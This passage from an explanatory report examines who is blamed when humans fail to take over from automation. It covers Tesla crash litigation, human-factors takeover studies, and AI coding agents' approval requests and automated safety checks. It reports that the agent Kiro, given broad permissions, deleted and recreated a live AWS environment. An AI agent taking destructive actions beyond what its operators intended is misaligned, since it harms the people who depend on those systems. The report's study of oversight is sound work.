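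The Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is more serious, because courts usually judge a design partly by what was feasible and normal when the company sold it. NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers weakens it, since Tesla's safeguards were the ones that fell short of the norm, but NHTSA published that comparison five years after the crash.

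Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's account of their brief, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Three times Tesla's share would be about $128 million and three times the whole loss about $387 million, so the limit would reduce the award only if the court based it on Tesla's share.

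In both the Gardena and Key Largo crashes, a car on Autopilot ran a red light on a road outside the conditions for which Tesla recommended the system, and the driver could have prevented the deaths by watching the road. The legal outcomes differed partly because of who chose the defendant. Prosecutors in California charged only the driver, and their case was about whether he was guilty. In Florida, the victims' side settled with the driver and took Tesla to trial, where the jury could divide the fault between the driver and the company.

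Neither man is a clear example of a moral crumple zone. McGee had control of the car until he bent down, he admitted his mistake, and a jury that heard the evidence against Tesla still assigned him two-thirds of the fault. Riad is closer to Elish's description because only he faced punishment. But the facts suggest he deserved some of the blame, and his sentence was fairly light for a crash that killed two people.

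### Settlements and newer crashes

Tesla settled many similar lawsuits before *Benavides* and has kept settling them since. On February 18, 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his 2014 Model S hit a fire truck at about 70 mph on a California freeway. The crash seriously injured his brother, who was in the passenger seat. The car had been on Autopilot for about 12 minutes. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), the lawsuit claimed advertising by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led Mendoza to think the car would drive itself.

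Tesla replied that Mendoza had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that Musk's statements, including one that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, could support a claim. Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury heard the case, and kept the terms confidential.

Tesla has also won in court. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, undid a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. The decision concerned whether the customers could sue as a group, so it does not show whether Tesla misled anyone.

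Drivers sometimes blame the system when the evidence points to them. In 2026 a Model 3 hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026)). The NTSB found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The driver started this handover, so the crash supports Tesla's explanation much better than the crashes in which a car on Autopilot hit a stopped fire truck. The finding does not explain why he pressed the pedal, and NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

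### Full Self-Driving and the time to react

In October 2025, NHTSA opened its first investigation of traffic violations involving FSD. The investigation covers almost 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most of the incidents, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

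These incidents differ from the Autopilot crashes because a driver can see a fire truck on a freeway for several seconds but cannot foresee a lane change that the car has not announced. In some of the reported incidents, drivers seem to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene, so NHTSA is examining whether they had enough warning and time. If they did not, watching the road carefully would not have been enough, and the argument that the driver should have taken over would be much weaker than it was against Riad or McGee.

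The other FSD investigation is about glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras, with software that is supposed to detect when their view is poor and alert the driver. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

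In March 2026 NHTSA moved this investigation to the stage that can lead to a recall. In its July letter to Tesla, the agency said the drivers may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that they needed to intervene. That would count in their favor under Devitt's conditions for blame. But a driver can see fog or glare through the windshield, even if he can't tell how badly it affects the cameras.

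The letter asks Tesla how long the system takes to detect poor visibility, to alert the driver and then to disengage. It also asks for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The answers could show how much time Tesla expected drivers to need, and whether its engineers had warned that dropping radar would leave drivers less time.

### Who answers for a robotaxi

Tesla's robotaxis raise the question of who is blamed when a car has no driver. The company began carrying passengers in Model Ys in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service there with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety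 standards, but the audit does not deal with liability.

A passenger in a Cybercab cannot steer or brake, so it would be very hard to blame them for failing to take over. Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator for traffic law purposes while the system is driving. Tesla makes the Cybercab and runs the service, so anyone a Cybercab injures could sue Tesla as both manufacturer and operator. Tesla could still argue that another road user caused the crash.

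The employees in the early Model Ys were there to watch for trouble, as Vasquez was, but they sat on the side of the car without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's private customers remain responsible for whatever FSD (Supervised) does in their cars, and they have no immunity like the one British law will give users of approved automated cars.

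## AI agents that hand decisions back to a person

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents widely, with tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, and other office workers have begun to use them. An agent works alone until it reaches an action it has no permission to take, then asks a person to approve it. Published figures suggest that people take over badly from agents too, although they should find it much easier than taking over from Autopilot. An agent will wait indefinitely for an answer, whereas Autopilot gave George McGee less than two seconds' notice in Key Largo.

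### Who sets the limits

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each action. Users who found this tedious could tell it not to ask again about a certain command, write rules allowing whole classes of commands, or turn off the requests. Kiro also asks before acting by default, and its users choose what it may do without asking, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The autonomy of both tools therefore depends on their users' settings.

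The agent can also hand a decision back without reaching a permission limit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 turns, each covering the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. When Claude Code stopped to consult the user, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of these stops), and only 11 percent of the time to get approval or confirmation.

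In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

### Why an approval request is a handover

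When an agent asks for approval, it signals that it has reached its limit and a person must now decide. This handover is narrower than the one on Flight 447, because the person makes only one decision and the agent then resumes work. A handover can also happen when a user interrupts the agent, or when the user has allowed a dangerous command in advance. In the second case, the agent runs the command without asking, and the user may learn of it only from the damage.

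An approval request gives a person time to decide, but they may not know enough to decide well. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process before taking over. Someone who receives a request after an agent has worked alone for 45 minutes has to reconstruct what it did or trust it. Such long stretches are rare. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

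### How closely people look

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are not necessarily being careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode. Its published totals give this breakdown:

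| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so they would have added little as a backup. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

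The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. Its data from real use showed a similar result, though. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode had still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

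People also loosen the limits on agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Over the same span, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble, which is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing some commands in advance, and many of those rules allowed practically anything.

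Auto mode spares people most of these requests but leaves them with the ones an automated check could not settle. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. This arrangement resembles the one Bainbridge described. A person who sees few requests may read each one more carefully, or may have lost track of the work by the time one arrives. The experiment does not show which, because its testers faced a steady stream of requests.

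### Who answers for an approved action

An approval records that a person said yes, but not what that person understood. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that as agents produce more code, reviewers' formal approval reflects less and less real understanding of it, and that adding automated checks makes this worse. After an accident, the approval could be vivid evidence, like the recording of a copilot's stick or the video of Vasquez's eyes.

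*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service for coding agents and found that they treat whatever the agent does as an extension of the user's intent. Under these terms, users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did alone. Tesla drivers accept much the same terms before they first use Autosteer. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of human responsibility in software projects that use agents, found that the documentation has the structure Elish describes.

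Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object to this on safety engineering grounds. They argue that accidents come from whole organizations, and that many current approaches to AI safety shift the job of noticing risk onto front-line developers and users. The approval figures support their argument, because a safeguard that catches about one dangerous command in seven is weak.

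### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025 a customer system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's account of a February 2026 Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that this outage and an earlier one involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

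Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It denied that a second outage had hit AWS, and a spokesperson later said the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

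Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved but called its involvement a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said the employee had "broader permissions than expected". AWS told CRN that Kiro "puts developers in control" because it asks for authorization by default. Amazon's account is therefore that the engineer was in control but had been given too much access, whereas the Financial Times reported that the engineers had let the agent choose what to do.

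Kiro was limited by both its role, the set of permissions that determines what an account can change in Amazon's systems, and its approval setting, which determines what it may do without asking. Amazon's explanation is about the role, and a narrower role probably would have prevented the outage. Its remark about asking by default is about the approval setting, but neither account establishes whether Kiro asked before it deleted the environment. If Kiro did ask, an engineer had a real last chance to stop it; otherwise, someone had given up that chance earlier, perhaps without expecting anything so drastic.

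Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is true of the excessive access, but an engineer working by hand would have had to choose to delete the environment, and might well have reconsidered.

The term "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the error, and Amazon has not said who misconfigured the role. If an engineer had more access than anyone expected, the fault may lie with whoever granted it or with the process for granting it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests the same. Amazon's leaders had also set a goal that 80 percent of developers would use Kiro every week, according to Engadget, so the engineers were not using it purely on their own initiative.

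The engineer's case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Amazon's explanation protected the reputation of a product it sells, as Elish's theory predicts. However, Amazon did not name the engineer, the press reports mention no punishment, and the outage did little harm. Amazon also answered for the outage in public, though it did so by pointing to an employee.

A similar argument followed in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that four serious incidents had hit Amazon's shopping website in a week. Amazon said that only one involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It again cited user error, but this time added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. According to CNBC's reporting, as relayed by Fortune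 (2026), an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The deletion may have been a correction or an attempt to protect the tools.

Blaming the AI would have been no better as an explanation. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling an agent autonomous draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it. By their reasoning, Amazon was right to look for a human decision behind the deletion, but it named only the one closest to the accident.

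### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Outside software, some workers have to answer for AI decisions they had no chance to approve. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used a decision-making or decision-support system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. They then compared who made the decisions, who could contest them and who had to explain them.

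The doctors kept the final say and the responsibility for it. In finance, software approved or refused loans, and bankers had to tell the customers. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could only apologize. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed medical or natural disasters, but the system gave them little ability to take this into account. In management, the system's recommendation became the default. A recruiting director said that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

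Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of their authority has moved to the AI. The mismatch is clearest among the bankers. They had less control than a programmer who can refuse a command, but they described awkward conversations, not blame for an accident. The sample is small, and each arrangement appeared in only one line of work, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital.

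*The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, describes a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology published in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. The study found that employers expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions they had not made. The post also describes a paper in the journal Digital Society on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the successive steps of an agent's work. The paper proposes a conceptual framework and does not measure the effect.

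In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system limited people overseeing an automated task to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants with one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than participants with six did. If workers generally think this way, they may not blame the people who designed the choices, even when the design left them almost no choice.

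### The case for naming one person

Many experts think the greater danger is that nobody takes responsibility. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72 percent of the 29 experts who responded agreed. The organizers advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. One panelist, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, described the alternative as a person shrugging off responsibility after a model recommends an action and an agent carries it out.

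Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems go wrong. Naming someone in advance addresses this problem. It also lets that person insist on narrower permissions or refuse the job, which they can't do if they are chosen after an accident.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for the same conclusion on philosophical grounds. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" when operators cannot predict what a machine will do, because blaming the operators then seems unfair and blaming the machine seems pointless. The paper argues that an overseer's duty is to set the norms an agent must work under and keep them up to date. Someone who takes on that duty must answer for the results even if they are not at fault, which the paper calls "strict moral answerability".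 This separates having to answer for the results from deserving blame for them, a distinction that was often missing after the aviation accidents.

The argument applies much better to a person who sets an agent's limits than to one who receives its fiftieth approval request of the day. The same panel's organizers advised companies to govern the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that uses it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* similarly proposes making people responsible for batches of work or whole systems instead of individual approvals. A bank that followed this advice would hold responsible whoever chose the loan software and could change it. The banker at the counter would be left to explain the software's decisions, with better information.

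## Whether people can take over in time

People who blame a driver or pilot for failing to take over usually assume that a reasonably careful person would have managed it. Psychologists and engineers have tested this assumption by having a machine do the work for a while and then stop. Most of the recent experiments involve cars.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h (75 mph) on a three-lane freeway. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and did not need watching. The drivers also had a visual search task to do on a screen. After about 14 minutes the car ahead swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. At the same moment a tone and an icon signaled the driver to take over.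 Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. A smaller group drove the same route by hand.

Among drivers who braked, those given five seconds' warning did so after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 3.1 seconds. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 meters per second, and at the braking rate assumed for Tempe it needs 79 meters to stop. A driver with five seconds' warning therefore had to brake within 2.6 seconds, so the average driver had about half a second to spare. With seven seconds' warning, the average driver had about a second and a half to spare. The longer warning helped, although drivers used about half of the extra time before braking.

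They could also steer into the empty middle lane, and here the results were worse. Only a few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder for a car in the blind spot. Drivers who had just taken over braked and swerved two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along, even with seven seconds' warning. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The comparison is rough, because Gold and colleagues could use data from only 13 manual drivers, but the differences are large.

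A driver can have both hands on the wheel within a couple of seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. Researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening around the system, what the system is doing and what is likely to come next. Most experiments measure the time until the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake, so a driver who swerves without looking is recorded as faster than one who checks the mirror first.

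### The average driver and the slow one

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, such as a planned exit from a highway. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 meters in 1.9 seconds and 800 meters in 25.7 seconds. The researchers advised designers to plan for the full range of times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

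Nothing was forcing the drivers with the longest times to hurry, so those times don't show that they couldn't have acted sooner. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review which found that drivers take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when they are not under time pressure.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

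| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at a screen, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
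| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Age made no clear difference.

These averages are too optimistic as a guide to safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions depend on the slowest responses, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep. The averages usually exclude drivers who never responded. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many had practice that a real driver would lack. Nearly all the studies used simulators, though, where drivers may react more slowly because they know nobody can get hurt. The conditions with the slowest averages also had the widest spread of times. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe warning time, although one earlier review had suggested that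 ten seconds was adequate.

Some warnings in real accidents gave too little time by any of these standards. The alert in Tempe came a fifth of a second before impact, less time than even the fastest group needed on average. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds, which is close to the average for drivers. But most of the drivers were responding to a clear request, while the Lion Air pilots had to work out what was wrong.

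### Watching the road and still crashing

Autopilot often gives no warning before it drives into something, so the driver has to realize that the car is not going to brake. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this kind of silent handover on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car almost perfectly for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the car ahead swerved around a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car when the Volvo was about three seconds away from it.

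In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only a brief instruction to supervise the car, and the Volvo braked by itself. More than a third of them took their eyes off the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one did so for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. They had been driving for only half an hour, with two researchers in the car. This decline in monitoring, which follows from supervising a machine that usually works, is called automation complacency.

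The other 76 drivers got reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen of them also read a two-page manual on their duty to supervise. The remaining 60 took a half-hour class, with videos, which explained that the system did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. This time the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

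| Instruction | Hands on wheel required | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | No | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Yes | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle, and the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Seven of the nine who crashed in the hands-on groups had their hands on the wheel beforehand. The drivers had enough time to steer around the obstacle, since there was no other traffic and all 55 who avoided it did so by steering. Stopping would have been harder, because a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have needed about 56 of the 60 meters available.

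The reminders did improve attention. Drivers who got them looked at the road 93 percent of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76 percent for those without. But many of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One said, "I did not do it [intervene] because I trusted the car." In the groups that took the class, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realized too late that they needed to act.

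Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. All but one were looking at the road in the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never steered. Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer any sooner than the others. Trust made a much bigger difference. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. But the drivers reported their trust after the event, so a crash may have influenced their answers.

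Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake wait until an obstacle looks larger before they act. The drivers may also have looked at the obstacle without noticing it. It came briefly into view on a bend about 11 seconds ahead, and several who crashed said they had not seen it until the car in front moved, although their eyes had been on it. Some drivers were also less attentive than the headline result suggests. In the class groups, 38 percent of those who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash.

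This experiment has other weaknesses. The drivers knew they were in a study, and some said afterward that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues did not test people driving by hand past the same obstacle, though it is hard to believe that more than a quarter of them would have hit it. The 28 percent is not a crash rate for ordinary roads. The experiment does show that a driver can be looking ahead, with hands on the wheel and a recent lesson on the system's limits, and still wait for the car to act.

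A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had a similar result. Participants using driver assistance that let them take their hands off the wheel made their first relevant maneuver significantly later than people driving by hand, which left them closer to a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

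Bainbridge argued that operators lose their skills when a machine does the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practiced with all the automatic flying aids turned off, yet the group's ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. The pilots kept more of their skill than Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect.

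The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach.

Casner and colleagues then disabled the automatic failure warnings and introduced faults, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong, as ice had done on Flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning came on. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. So experienced pilots were commonly misled by a false airspeed, but most did not respond to a stall warning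 by pulling the nose up, as the flying copilot on Flight 447 did.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who were more often thinking about something other than the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose these skills if they stop following what the automation is doing. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 pilots, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without automation. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced for puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

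### When people take over well

Most of the Volvo drivers steered around the obstacle easily, and the average driver in Gold and colleagues' simulator braked in time. Drivers did better after a single earlier takeover, which suggests that carmakers could improve responses by having customers practice taking over.

A clear request to take over seems to solve much of the problem with trust. In later test-track experiments in Sweden, drivers met a similar obstacle in a car that did all the driving and signaled them to take over before they reached it. Fewer of them crashed than in the Volvo study, and once they had taken control, they understood that avoiding the obstacle was up to them. An announced handover therefore has an advantage over constant supervision, even though the driver may be reading or watching a film beforehand. It works only if the car detects early enough that it is reaching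 its limits, which the car that killed Elaine Herzberg failed to do.

Monitoring drivers also helps. The reminders in the Volvo experiments eliminated very long glances away from the road, which would have prevented some of the crashes in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck. Requiring hands on the wheel may help with other failures too. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers coped better with a car drifting out of its lane when the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road. They also suggest that drivers would trust the car less and steer more if it kept to its lane less precisely, though engineers may be reluctant to design it that way.

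Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, to give the driver more time, and a ban on handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. Victor and colleagues go further, arguing that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting and the driver is in charge.

### Why Google gave up on the handover

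In 2012 Google let employees from outside its self-driving car team use its modified Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commute. They had to promise to watch the road the whole time, and they knew that a camera was filming them. Google wrote in the project's monthly report for October 2015 that the volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but that some soon stopped paying attention. While his car was traveling at 65 mph, one turned around to look for his laptop on the back seat. John Krafcik, the chief executive of Waymo, which the project became, told reporters in 2017 that the videos had also shown people napping and putting on makeup.

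Google concluded that people quickly trust a machine once they see it work, and then struggle to switch between relaxing and driving. It also doubted that a driver who had just taken control would understand the surrounding traffic well enough to make the right decision. It cited government research in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. Google decided to build only cars that needed no help from the person inside and that would also serve people who cannot drive.

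The commuter trial was not a controlled experiment, and Google did not publish how many of the volunteers had misbehaved. It also had a business reason to prefer a car without a driver. But the volunteers behaved much like the drivers in the first Volvo experiment, and they did so on a real freeway, where a crash could have killed them. Google kept safety drivers in its test cars for years afterward, so it still relied on handovers to trained employees while it developed a driverless car.

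## Whom people blame after a failed takeover

Drivers and pilots often take over too late even when they are trying to do their job, but the people who judge them afterward may not allow for that. Psychologists study these judgments by having participants read a vignette, a short description of an invented accident, and rate how responsible each party was. Researchers change details, such as whether the driver was paying attention, to see which ones affect the ratings.

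### Robyn and Robocar

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and randomly assigned each to read one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car called Robocar had driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encountered a situation it did not recognize and prompted its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to take control, and the car crashed.

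| What Robyn was doing | For how long |
|---|---|
| Watching the car and the road | Throughout |
| Looking for a podcast on the car's screen | A few seconds |
| Thinking about dinner | A few seconds |
| Reading news articles on the car's screen | A few minutes |
| Daydreaming about a holiday | Intended as minutes, but printed as "a few seconds" |

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn was of the situation, how able Robyn was to take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, Robocar and its manufacturer each were for the accident.

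Participants understood that distraction makes a takeover harder. They rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware than an attentive one, and the published estimates imply that they rated her about 23 points less able to take control. But her perceived ability hardly affected how much they blamed her. On the best estimate, a Robyn who seemed 50 points less able would receive only 3.5 points less blame, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Distraction itself raised blame by about 10 points, and it made no clear difference whether Robyn had chosen to listen to a podcast or had drifted into thinking about dinner.

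Robyn received by far the most blame in every version. The manufacturer's rating was about 56 points lower and the car's about 65 points lower, and neither rose when Robyn was less able to act. The attentive Robyn got only about 10 points less blame than the distracted one.

With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small shift of blame to the manufacturer. The participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a car with this kind of automation. Beckers and colleagues think opinions may change as more people use such cars.

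### The culpability gap

Beckers and colleagues assume that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. To show how far participants departed from this, they plotted each person's ratings of Robyn's ability and responsibility, using only the distracted versions. A diagonal line marks where the two ratings are equal. Someone who gave Robyn 30 for ability and 80 for responsibility appears 50 points above the line, in what the researchers call a culpability gap. They found the mismatch most pronounced where participants thought Robyn had little ability to take control.

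The term "culpability gap" can mislead, because the philosophers who introduced it, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, use it for nearly the opposite problem. According to the glossary in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), they mean a situation in which nobody can be blamed for a harm. In the Robocar experiment, too much of the blame goes to the driver, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

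The figure does not measure how excessive the blame was. The two ratings measure different things, and 30 points of ability need not justify exactly 30 points of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues describe the line as only a qualitative illustration. They also deliberately asked about responsibility broadly, to capture causal, moral and legal responsibility as well as the duties of a role. A participant who gave Robyn 80 may have meant that taking over was Robyn's job, not that Robyn deserved 80 points of blame.

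### Why participants blamed the driver

Participants' written reasons for their ratings also raise a serious objection to the assumption behind the diagonal line. Many said that Robyn should have supervised the car and not become distracted. Others said that Robyn had accepted this duty by choosing to buy or drive such a car, or that the manual would have made the duty clear. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react, and these participants blamed Robyn less.

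On this view, Robyn's ability at the moment of the takeover is the wrong thing to measure. A drunk driver is less able to brake than a sober one but is no less to blame, because he chose to drink and then drive. A driver who starts reading the news has also chosen to give up some ability. Participants could therefore consistently believe that Robyn was unable to prevent the crash and was fully to blame for it.

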